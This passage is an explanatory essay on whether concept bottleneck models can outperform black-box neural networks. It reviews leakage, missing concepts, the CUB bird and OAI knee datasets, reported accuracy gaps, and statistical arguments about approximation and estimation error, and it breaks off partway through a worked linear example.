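# When Concept Bottleneck Models Outperform Black-Box Networks

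## What concept bottleneck models are and what they are compared with

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of attributes that people have named, called concepts, such as whether a bird has a black wing or whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone, and the word "bottleneck" refers to this restriction.

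The idea behind concept bottleneck models is older than the name. Around 2009, some systems recognised faces and animal species through hand-picked attributes, but ordinary neural networks, which go straight from image to answer, soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the belief that accuracy and human-readable concepts conflict to that episode. Koh and colleagues rebuilt the design with modern networks and compared it with ordinary ones, and the present dispute starts from their results.

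### A bird and a knee

The input is x, its concepts are c, and the label to predict is y. The concept encoder, g, maps x to a list of predicted concepts. The label predictor, f, maps that list to a predicted label, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

Suppose x is a photograph of a crow. The concept encoder turns the pixels into 112 scores, one for each attribute on a fixed list. If the encoder works well, the score for "black wing" is high and the score for "red wing" is low. The label predictor has a weight for every pairing of an attribute with one of 200 species. For each species, it multiplies the scores by that species' weights and adds the results, then predicts the species with the largest total. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the encoder is a large image network but the label predictor is a single layer of weights, so anyone can look up which attributes count towards "crow" and by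 how much.

For a knee x-ray, the encoder produces ten numbers. Each estimates how advanced one finding is, such as bone spurs on the inner side of the shinbone or narrowing of the gap between the bones. The label predictor, here a small three-layer network, combines them into a single estimate of how severe the arthritis is.

Because the concepts lie between the model's two parts, a person can overrule them. An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a value supplied at test time, usually by a person, and recomputes the label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, f runs again, and the model names the right species without retraining. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes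 a number inside the model and has no bearing on what causes what in the patient. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling could still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

Researchers compare concept bottleneck models with black-box models, which are trained on inputs and task labels but not concept labels. Some papers call these standard models. Koh and colleagues gave their black-box model the same layers as the bottleneck model, including a narrow layer of 112 units for birds or ten for knees, but did not train those units to match concepts such as wing colour or bone spurs. They tried to recover the concepts from the network's internal activations with linear probes, which are simple predictors. On the bird task, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for bottleneck models whose encoder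 had learned from concept labels alone. Even a perfect probe would not show how to change one concept inside the network and observe the effect on its answer.

### Training the two parts

Training requires examples with both a label y and concept labels c. It uses two losses, or penalties for error. L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, summed over all concepts, and L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, each minimising the loss below over the whole training set.

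| Model | Loss for the concept encoder g | Loss for the label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential bottleneck | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint bottleneck | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |
| Black box | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | the same loss, at the same time |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones in use, including any mistakes. Sequential training removes that mismatch by training the label predictor on the encoder's actual output, so it can adapt to the encoder's systematic errors. Joint training also lets the predicted concepts shift in whatever direction improves label prediction.

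In joint training, the weight λ (lambda) sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the label loss. The model approaches the black box as λ falls towards zero and the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. At 0.01, the loss for each of the 112 bird attributes has a hundredth of the weight of the species loss.

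### Leakage and missing concepts

The restriction is weaker than it looks because a concept label is often a plain yes or no, while the encoder usually outputs a graded score, which can carry more information. Leakage is any information the label predictor gets from a concept's predicted value beyond the concept's meaning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under this definition, a concept leaks when its predicted value has more mutual information with the label, or with another concept, than its true value has.

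Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used images with no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and could not help predict the label. They trained g on the concepts first, and then f on the probabilities that g produced. The model predicted the label correctly 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the encoder's dividing line between 4s and other digits, and that distance happened to correlate with whether the digit was odd or even.

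Sequential training does not rule out leakage, since the encoder in that experiment learned without the label. Joint training can make leakage far worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained the knee model with one concept in the bottleneck instead of ten, repeating this for each concept. They measured root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the size of a typical miss, in grades of arthritis. A label predictor given the true value of the single concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model, given only its own predicted value for that concept, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The true value of one concept does not contain enough information about the grade to explain such a low error, so the predicted value must have carried additional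 information. The independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the predictor given the true value.

A missing concept is an attribute that matters for the label but is not in the concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey more than a hundred papers in *What's in the Bottle?* and state that a concept set is complete only if the input holds no further information about the label once the concepts are known. Developers rarely know beforehand which concepts would make a set complete.

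Missing concepts also encourage leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, labeled each example by whether at least two of them were yes, and then left the third concept out of the bottleneck. They scored the models by AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An ordinary network given the true values of the two remaining concepts reached 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, but only because its two concept scores also carried information about the third. Its high AUC would look like a success for human concepts, but a good part of it came from this leakage.

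Some designers deliberately add a side channel, a path by which information reaches the label predictor without passing through the concepts. It might be a group of extra units with no assigned meaning. A side channel can make up for missing concepts, but, as Koh and colleagues point out, users can no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel may still carry the old wing colour after a user changes it in the bottleneck.

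### The photographs and the x-rays

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, because each new concept means going through the whole dataset again, and few datasets have them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs and six used the knee x-rays.

The bird collection is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which crowd workers labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the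 crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

The vote removed noise, but it also gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when the wing is out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-wide labels with the workers' original labels for each image and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. They also trained classifiers on the original labels without the photographs. The best identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The original labels are noisy, and a photograph may show real detail that a yes-or-no label cannot record, so a model that relies on these attributes could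 exceed 37.5%. Still, the labelled attributes alone do not account for the accuracy these models reach on CUB.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and followed them over many years, according to the *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page of NIAMS, the US federal institute for arthritis research. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 of them and put each patient in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which they reduced to a scale from 0 to 3 by merging the two lowest grades. The concepts are ten graded findings of bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Radiologists scored these for each x-ray, and the researchers filled in missing scores with zeros. Two knees with the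 same grade can have different findings. Doctors define the grade partly by such findings, so OAI is close to an ideal case for a bottleneck, whereas bird species have no comparable definition in terms of the 112 attributes.

### The first comparison

Koh and colleagues trained every model on the full training data and tested it on images not used in training. The figures after the ± sign are two standard deviations across repeated training runs. Lower values are better throughout.

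| Model | OAI: error in grades (RMSE) | CUB: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Black box | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |

On the OAI knee x-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks had an error 0.023 of a grade lower than the black box's, a reduction of about 5%. The gain is small but well outside the spread between runs. The independent bottleneck's lead of 0.006 is not clearly outside that spread and may be due to chance. Margeloiu and colleagues reran the three schemes and got nearly the same errors, 0.42 for sequential and joint training and 0.44 for independent. They also found that a label predictor given the ten true findings has an error of only 0.16, so most of the difficulty on OAI lies in getting the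 findings from the x-ray rather than in predicting the grade from them.

The black box was the most accurate model on the bird dataset, CUB. It got 17.5% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint bottleneck and about 24% for the other two bottlenecks. The joint model closed most of the gap between those two and the black box, using a training scheme that lets the concept scores move towards whatever helps the species prediction. This did not seem to make its concepts less accurate, since it got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, slightly fewer than the other bottlenecks. But this figure proves little on CUB, because the attribute labels follow from the species, so a model that recognises the species can get all of them right without looking for the attributes themselves.

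Koh and colleagues trained another black box without the narrow layer, and its errors were practically the same, 0.443 on the knees and 0.173 on the birds, so the layer had not put the original at a disadvantage. They also trained a multitask model, which learns the concepts and the label together but does not predict the label from the concepts. Comparing against this model helps show whether the extra labels alone explain any gain.

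Koh and colleagues called the two kinds of model comparable overall, but others have treated the loss of accuracy on birds as typical. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the restriction as often lowering accuracy. Knab and colleagues list the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy among the field's central challenges, though they grant that early bottleneck models with full concept labels matched or beat black boxes.

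If using human concepts always reduces accuracy, developers always have a reason to avoid models that people can inspect. This applies even in medicine, where Skirzyński and colleagues report that clinicians hesitate to rely on accurate melanoma detectors they cannot check. But if the loss depends on the task and the data, developers have that reason only in some cases, and it is useful to know which.

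Concept bottleneck models have outperformed black-box networks in three settings, all of which already appear in Koh and colleagues' paper. The first is a small training set in which every example has concept labels. The second is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in use. For example, every robin in the training images might appear against the sky, while the robins in the test images stand on grass. Researchers call any such difference between training and test data a distribution shift. The third is expert correction, in which someone who can recognise a bone spur or a wing colour corrects the model's predicted concepts at test time.

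## The case that human concepts always cost accuracy

On the knee x-rays, two kinds of bottleneck model beat the black box with the full training data, although there is a simple argument that they should not. The label predictor in a bottleneck model receives only the concepts, so any other information in the input is lost, whereas a black-box model keeps all of it. The bottleneck can therefore tie at best, and in practice it will lose because nobody manages to list every useful attribute. People often add that systems built on human knowledge have a poor record against systems that learn from data, and that people may have no words for some of the features that matter.

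### The information argument

The argument compares the best possible rules, not particular trained networks. The best rule that sees the input x picks the most probable label for that x, so its accuracy is the average of max P(y | x) over all inputs. A rule that sees only the predicted concepts g(x) can do no better than pick the most probable label given those concepts, so its accuracy is at most the average of max P(y | g(x)). This second average cannot exceed the first, because every bottleneck model f(g(x)) is itself a rule for predicting the label from x.

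Suppose there are four equally common types of input, A, B, C and D, with labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. The only concept is present in A and B and absent in C and D.

| Input type | Label | Concept | Best rule on the concept | Best rule on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | present | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | present | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | absent | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | absent | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The rule based on the input is always right. The concept has the same value for C and D, so the rule based on it mislabels one of them and is right 75% of the time, no better than always answering 1. Mutual information shows the same loss. The label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the input removes all of it, while knowing the concept removes only 0.31 bits. More generally, by the data processing inequality, no processing of x can increase the information it gives about y.

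This proves that the bottleneck can do no better, but not that it must do worse. A single concept that separated D from the other three types would match the rule on the input exactly. To show that the bottleneck must do worse, the argument also needs the premise that real concept sets are incomplete. Debot and Marra (2025) write in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that it is often infeasible to design concepts that capture everything the task requires, and that this "makes a performance gap inevitable". Knab and colleagues similarly write that when a concept set lacks information the task requires, "performance necessarily degrades".

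Concepts can omit information about the label without lowering accuracy. Suppose 90% of type C inputs and 60% of type D inputs have label 1, and the concept merges the two types. The input holds more information about the label than the concept does, but the best guess is 1 for both types, so merging them does not lower accuracy. Accuracy falls only when the concepts merge inputs that have different best guesses.

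A bottleneck model can also lose accuracy when its concepts are complete, because designers often keep the label predictor simple so that people can read it. Debot and Marra give an example with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 1 when exactly one concept is yes. The concepts fully determine the label, but a single layer of weights can get at most three of the four combinations right. A small neural network would get all four right, but it would be harder to inspect.

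The main difficulty for the argument is leakage, which occurs when a score encodes more than its concept. The 75% cap in the example does not hold for graded scores. If the scores for A, B, C and D were 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, each would fall on the correct side of 0.5, and a label predictor could still reach 100% by answering 0 whenever the score is below 0.2. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies this as a design flaw, because nothing in the training prevents leakage. The information argument therefore applies to human concepts in the strict sense, where scores carry only their stated meaning, and it puts a much looser limit on the models that people actually train.

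Those who think concepts reduce accuracy can argue that leakage hides the loss. Saralajew and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They replaced the image network in a bird model with one whose features each depend on a small patch of the photograph, so that the score for a wing concept could no longer draw on the whole bird. A separate classifier trained to predict species from the concept scores was right 43% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary network's scores. The lower figure is close to the 37.5% that the workers' own labels support. Some of the 29-point drop must come from the patch network's features covering less of the photograph, so it doesn't exactly measure the accuracy lost by removing leakage. But it suggests that the small gap usually reported on birds understates that loss.

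### The record since 2009

In 2009, researchers could gain accuracy by using named attributes. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as gender, hair colour and face shape, then compared the attribute scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, their system was right 83.62% of the time, and its error rate was about 24% lower than that of the best earlier method.

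Five years later, *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% accuracy on the same test with a deep network trained on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. The error rate had fallen from 16.4% to under 3%, and Kumar and colleagues had measured human accuracy at 99.2%. Koh and colleagues trace the belief in a trade-off to systems from 2009, including Kumar and colleagues' and one by Lampert and others that identified animals by their attributes.

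The comparison with DeepFace changes too many things at once to show how much accuracy is lost by using attributes. Kumar and colleagues computed their attributes from hand-designed measurements of brightness, colour and edges, and they had about 125,000 confirmed attribute labels, which they bought from crowd workers in a month for less than $5,000. DeepFace had learned features and a far larger dataset. It also used some built-in human knowledge, aligning each face with an explicit model before passing it to the network. The comparison shows that learned features beat hand-designed ones. Nobody tested at the time whether a deep network with 65 named attributes in the middle would also have lost.

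*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect the same outcome again. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and finds that researchers' systems improve at first when they build in their own knowledge of a subject. Then computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems. In chess, the programs that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced methods that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

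Sutton's lesson only partly fits concept bottleneck models, which he does not discuss. The concept encoder is a learned network that can grow with data and computing power, but the list of concepts is fixed. A bird model with 112 attributes still has 112 after training on ten million more photographs, while a black box trained on the same photographs can keep finding new distinctions. Sutton describes this kind of plateau. But he also says that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and for some tasks that advantage may last indefinitely because cheaper computing does not add data. The knee dataset, for example, covers only a few thousand patients.

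### Features without names

A longer list of attributes would solve the problem only if people could name everything that matters. Kumar and colleagues doubted this in 2009. They observed that many visual cues to a person's identity "cannot be described – at least not concisely", and built a second system to capture them. Its classifiers measured how closely a part of a face, such as the eyes or mouth, resembled the same part of 60 reference people's faces. This system scored 84.14%, against 83.62% for the named attributes, and the two together scored 85.29%. These gains fit the argument, but the accuracies varied by 1.2 to 1.6 points between subsets of the test, so they are weak evidence that the unnamed features added anything.

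Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the general case in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. (Kim also co-wrote the original concept bottleneck paper.) They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that people lack. Their best-known example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and for which people still have no general explanation. They argue that the difference will grow as machines surpass people at more tasks. If so, a model restricted to human vocabulary would fall further behind as black-box networks improved.

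Their other main example points the opposite way. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond what human players knew, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Because people could learn these concepts, Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words for such concepts. A missing word would then explain why a particular bottleneck model loses today, without implying that every future one must. None of this measures how much accuracy a model loses because of missing words on an ordinary classification task, so one has to look at recent comparisons for that.

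### Accuracy gaps on full datasets

Most recent bottleneck models do not use human labels for each image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, the language model GPT-3 lists phrases that describe each class, and a vision-language model (a network trained on images with text) scores how well each phrase fits each image. The concept encoder learns to reproduce those scores from the output of a frozen image network, whose weights do not change during training. The black box is a single layer of weights on the output of the same frozen network, so the two models differ only in whether they predict from the phrase scores.

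With ResNet-50, an older image network, bottleneck models were clearly less accurate than black boxes. On ImageNet100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, the bottleneck model was 82.27% accurate and the black box 91.30%. Training the bottleneck model to imitate the black box's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.47%. On Places365, which has photographs of scenes, the bottleneck model trained this way was 35.44% accurate and the black box 47.33%.

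The researchers then kept the same ResNet-50 features on ImageNet100 but replaced the vision-language model that scored the phrases, which cut the accuracy gap from almost six points to just over one. With the strongest image network they tried, the best bottleneck model scored 96.14% and the black box 96.56%. Neither change added better human attributes, so a good part of the original gap came from how well the networks detected the concepts.

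Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, nearly closed the accuracy gap with a different method. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many separate patterns, to a frozen image network. A language model named each pattern based on the images that activated it most strongly. The researchers then kept the set of named concepts that best reconstructed the image network's output, and predicted the label from the reconstruction. The bottleneck model was less accurate than the black box on nine of 11 datasets, mostly by less than a point, and more accurate on the other two, the full ImageNet collection and the CUB birds.

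| Model | Dataset | Bottleneck (% correct) | Black box (% correct) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, ResNet-50 | Places365 | 35.44 | 47.33 | 11.89 |
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, ResNet-50 | ImageNet100 | 85.47 | 91.30 | 5.83 |
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, strongest image network | ImageNet100 | 96.14 | 96.56 | 0.42 |
| Gong and colleagues | Skin tumours (HAM10000) | 81.39 | 83.18 | 1.79 |
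| Gong and colleagues | Average of 11 datasets | 86.97 | 87.38 | 0.41 |
| Gong and colleagues | ImageNet | 84.48 | 83.90 | −0.58 |

In the last row, the bottleneck model outperformed the black box even though it started from the same image features and discarded part of them. By the information argument, the best rule on what was left cannot be better than the best rule on all the features, so the black box here was not the best rule on those features. The argument applies to ideal rules, and trained models can fall short of them by different amounts.

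Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, go further in automating the choice of concepts. They first train a black box, then repeatedly add whichever sparse-autoencoder pattern best explains the cases where the bottleneck model's predictions still differ from the black box's. The concepts are named last. The resulting models use an average of 145 concepts across six image datasets, and their average accuracy is 0.4 points below the black box's. They match the black box on most of the datasets, beat it on photographs of flowers, and come within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions.

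These results do not entirely refute the view that human concepts reduce accuracy. In the work of Gong, Stammer and their colleagues, the network learns the concepts, and people or language models name them afterwards. Someone who thinks people lack words for useful features would expect this result, because the accuracy loss disappears once the network can learn its own features. A name may also fit its concept only loosely, in which case the prediction depends on something other than the concept a person reads.

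The phrases in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* are a better test because the list is fixed in ordinary language before training. But the accuracy gap would also be small if the bottleneck did nothing. The paper shows that when the concept encoder and the label predictor are both single linear layers, together they are equivalent to one linear layer, so the model behaves like the black box whatever the concepts are. Models of that kind exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with random strings of letters as concepts. The paper's own models use a nonlinear encoder, which prevents this, and irrelevant concepts then lower accuracy by about 25 points. Even so, the paper says that its models trained to imitate a black box still need to be checked for leakage. The evidence suggests that the best bottleneck models now lose almost no accuracy on large datasets, but that the loss from using strictly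 human concepts remains uncertain and is probably larger.

### How strongly researchers hold the view

Few researchers claim that using human concepts always reduces accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* claims only that it often does. Debot and Marra call the loss "inevitable" when the concept set is incomplete, which they say is frequent in practice. Knab and colleagues say "necessarily" under the same condition, but elsewhere in their survey they say only that such models may face limits on performance.

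Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report a high trade-off between performance and interpretability mainly for models that discover concepts without concept labels. They attribute it to the heavy constraints that keep such concepts interpretable and to the lack of the additional information that concept labels provide. The five major limitations they list for models trained with concept labels include leakage and unreliable interventions, but not lower accuracy.

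The "always" in the strong version comes from the mathematics, and no experiment establishes it, so the mathematical assumptions matter.

### What the information argument assumes

The argument first assumes that there is enough data to find the best rule, which may not be true of a small training set. With the same four input types, a training set might contain only three examples, one A and two Ds. A black box that learns those two types and otherwise predicts the most common training label answers 1 for A and 0 for everything else. It is right about A and D but wrong about B and C, so it scores 50%. A bottleneck model learns to predict 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If its encoder recognises the concept in B, it gets A, B and D right and scores 75%. The best rule on the input would still score 100%, but three examples are not enough to find it.

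The second assumption is that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose that in training, D always appears against water and the other types always appear on land. "Water means 0" then fits the training data perfectly, and nothing in those data favors a rule based on type over one based on background. If the backgrounds are swapped at test time, the background rule is always wrong, while the rule on the concept is still right 75% of the time, provided that the concept encoder has not learned to use the background. A perfect rule on the input still exists for the new data, but the black box did not learn it. The assumption fails when backgrounds or other spurious correlations change between training and testing.

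The third assumption is that no information arrives at test time except the input. The inequality holds because g(x) is computed from x. If a photograph hides a bird's wing, no model can determine the wing's colour from the photograph, however much data it was trained on. A birdwatcher who saw the bird can enter the colour as a concept, and the model's answer then depends on something that x does not contain. Expert correction does not always break the assumption in this way. A radiologist who corrects a bone spur may only be reading from the x-ray what the encoder missed. In that case the information was already in the input, and the correction makes up for an encoder that fell short of the best rule.

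## The case that the right concepts can raise accuracy

The information argument applies to ideal rules, but a model trained on limited examples can fall far short of them. People who expect concepts to raise accuracy think that a restricted model often comes closer to the ideal. For some simple models, they have calculated exactly how much closer it comes and how many examples a black box needs to catch up.

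### Rudin's denial of the trade-off

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She calls a model interpretable if it has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of meaningful measurements. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS, which considers more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a computer-generated list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had rates of correct and false predictions similar to those of COMPAS. For images, Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training set, such as the head of a blue jay.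 These networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

Rudin also describes how a readable model can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the records included typed trouble tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones. A benchmark with a fixed dataset cannot measure this kind of gain.

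The mathematical part of the case rests on the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains when to expect a large set of similarly accurate models. Random noise in the outcomes makes complex models do badly on new data, which pushes the modeller towards simpler models, a larger share of which do about equally well. The argument therefore covers problems where the input does not determine the outcome, such as predicting whether a manhole will catch fire. Rudin contrasts these with image recognition, where a photograph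 of a chair always contains a chair, and acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate there.

By this reasoning, birds are a poor case for a bottleneck because a bird's species is not a matter of chance. Knee x-rays are a better case because their grades are uncertain. Two radiologists graded each one, and a third had to settle some of their disagreements. Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck did better than the black-box network on knees and worse on birds, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test. Also, the Rashomon argument implies only that a readable model can be nearly as good as the best. Explaining how a restricted model can beat a black-box network requires looking at what happens when data are scarce.

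### Estimation error

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) models the enforcement of interpretability without defining interpretability itself. A learner normally picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data, and enforcing interpretability limits it to a smaller set of rules. Whether accuracy suffers is then an ordinary question in statistical learning theory.

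That theory splits a model's error above the best possible into two parts. Approximation error is how much worse the best allowed rule is than the best possible rule. Estimation error is how much worse the learner's choice from limited data is than the best allowed rule. Restricting the allowed rules can raise approximation error but not lower it. It usually lowers estimation error, because fewer wrong rules happen to fit the data. The information argument covers only approximation error.

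Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every photograph, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the label depends on only three features, which people have named as concepts. A random set of 50 examples has about a 99% chance of containing all eight combinations of the three concepts. If it does, a bottleneck model that predicts the concepts correctly can learn the right label for every photograph. A black box that learned each of the 1,024 combinations separately would have training examples for at most 50 of them and would have to guess on the remaining 95% or more.

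Practical black boxes are less naive than that, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and one might learn to use only the three features that matter. Pretraining also helps. Koh and colleagues started both their bottleneck models and their black boxes from networks pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet, so the black boxes had much less to learn than their number of weights suggests. The bottleneck model also has estimation error, because its concept encoder is a large network that must learn the concepts from pixels.

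### An exact result for linear models

Koh and colleagues calculated the estimation error of both kinds of model for a case in which every relation is linear. The input has d independent, normally distributed coordinates. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these coordinates plus noise with variance s_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance s_Y². To simplify the algebra, they made the concepts' weight vectors perpendicular to one another and gave every weight vector, including the label's, length 1.

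The black box predicts the label directly from the d coordinates by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize squared error on the training data. The bottleneck model uses least squares twice, first to predict the concepts from the coordinates and then to predict the label from the concepts. The second step is trained on the true concepts, so this is independent training.

Even the best rule on the input cannot predict the noise, so we compare the models by excess error, which is their squared error minus that of the best rule. When the number of training examples n is large, fitting p weights adds an excess error of roughly p times the noise variance, divided by n. The two models therefore have the following excess errors.

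- The black box fits d weights and sees only the label, which contains both kinds of noise. Its excess error is about d(s_Y² + s_C²)/n.
- The bottleneck fits its d input weights against the concept noise only, and its k concept weights against the label noise. Its excess error is at most about (k·s_Y² + d·s_C²)/n.

The encoder actually fits d weights for each concept, but only one combination of the concepts reaches the label, so its errors count once. Dividing the second expression by the first gives Koh and colleagues' result, which holds as n grows without limit:

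excess error of bottleneck / excess error of black box ≤ ((k/d)·s_Y² + s_C²) / (s_Y² + s_C²)

With 10 concepts, 100 input coordinates, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the black box's excess error. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound is (0.01 + 1)/1.1, or 0.92, which guarantees only about 8% less excess error. For a large guaranteed advantage, the concepts must be few, and people must be able to label them with less noise than the answer.

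As the data grow, the ratio between the two models' excess errors stays the same, but the difference shrinks. With 10,000 examples in the favourable case, the black box's excess error is about 0.011 and the bottleneck's is about 0.002. Both models also have an unavoidable error of 1.1, so the bottleneck's total error is less than 1% lower.

The model's assumptions favour the bottleneck. The label depends on the input only through the concepts, so no concept is missing and the ratio can never exceed 1. Koh and colleagues also fitted the bottleneck's two steps to separate datasets of n examples each, but fitted the black box to only n examples. This makes no difference in the limit if the same n examples can have both concept and task labels, because the errors of the two steps are then uncorrelated to leading order. If the two kinds of label have to come from different examples, the fair comparison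 is with a black box fitted to 2n examples. Its excess error is half as large, so the two ratios double to 0.36 and 1.84.

Koh and colleagues offered this analysis as a first step toward explaining why their bottleneck models had lower error on the knee x-rays, but it explains little of that result. The error on the knees is 0.42 of a grade, and it falls to 0.16 with the true findings, so most of it comes from predicting the findings from the x-ray. The formula counts that part as concept noise. If both figures were pure noise, the ratio could not fall much below 0.85, however few concepts there were. This is a rough estimate, since part of the 0.42 is estimation error that more data would remove, and real networks are not linear.

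*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) extends the theory to linear networks with a middle layer. It uses Bayesian learning, which averages over all plausible weights. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the network's structure sets the constant of proportionality. An ordinary network can compute the same function with many different middle layers, but a bottleneck's concept labels help to single one out. Hayashi and Sawada found that the bottleneck changes the constant drastically, while a multitask model, which predicts the concepts and the label side by side, does not. Their error covers the concepts and the label together, so the result does not show which model predicts the label best.

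### A worked example with missing concepts

A second linear example allows for missing concepts. It is an illustration worked out by hand, and no experiment stands behind its numbers.

The input has 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates, which might be the output of a frozen image network. The label is a fixed weighted sum of them, without noise, and has variance 1. Fifty of the coordinates are concepts, which the concept model reads without error. They account for 80% of the label's variance, and the remaining share, e = 0.2, depends on coordinates that are not concepts. The risk is the average squared error on new data, so a model that always predicts the average label has a risk of 1.

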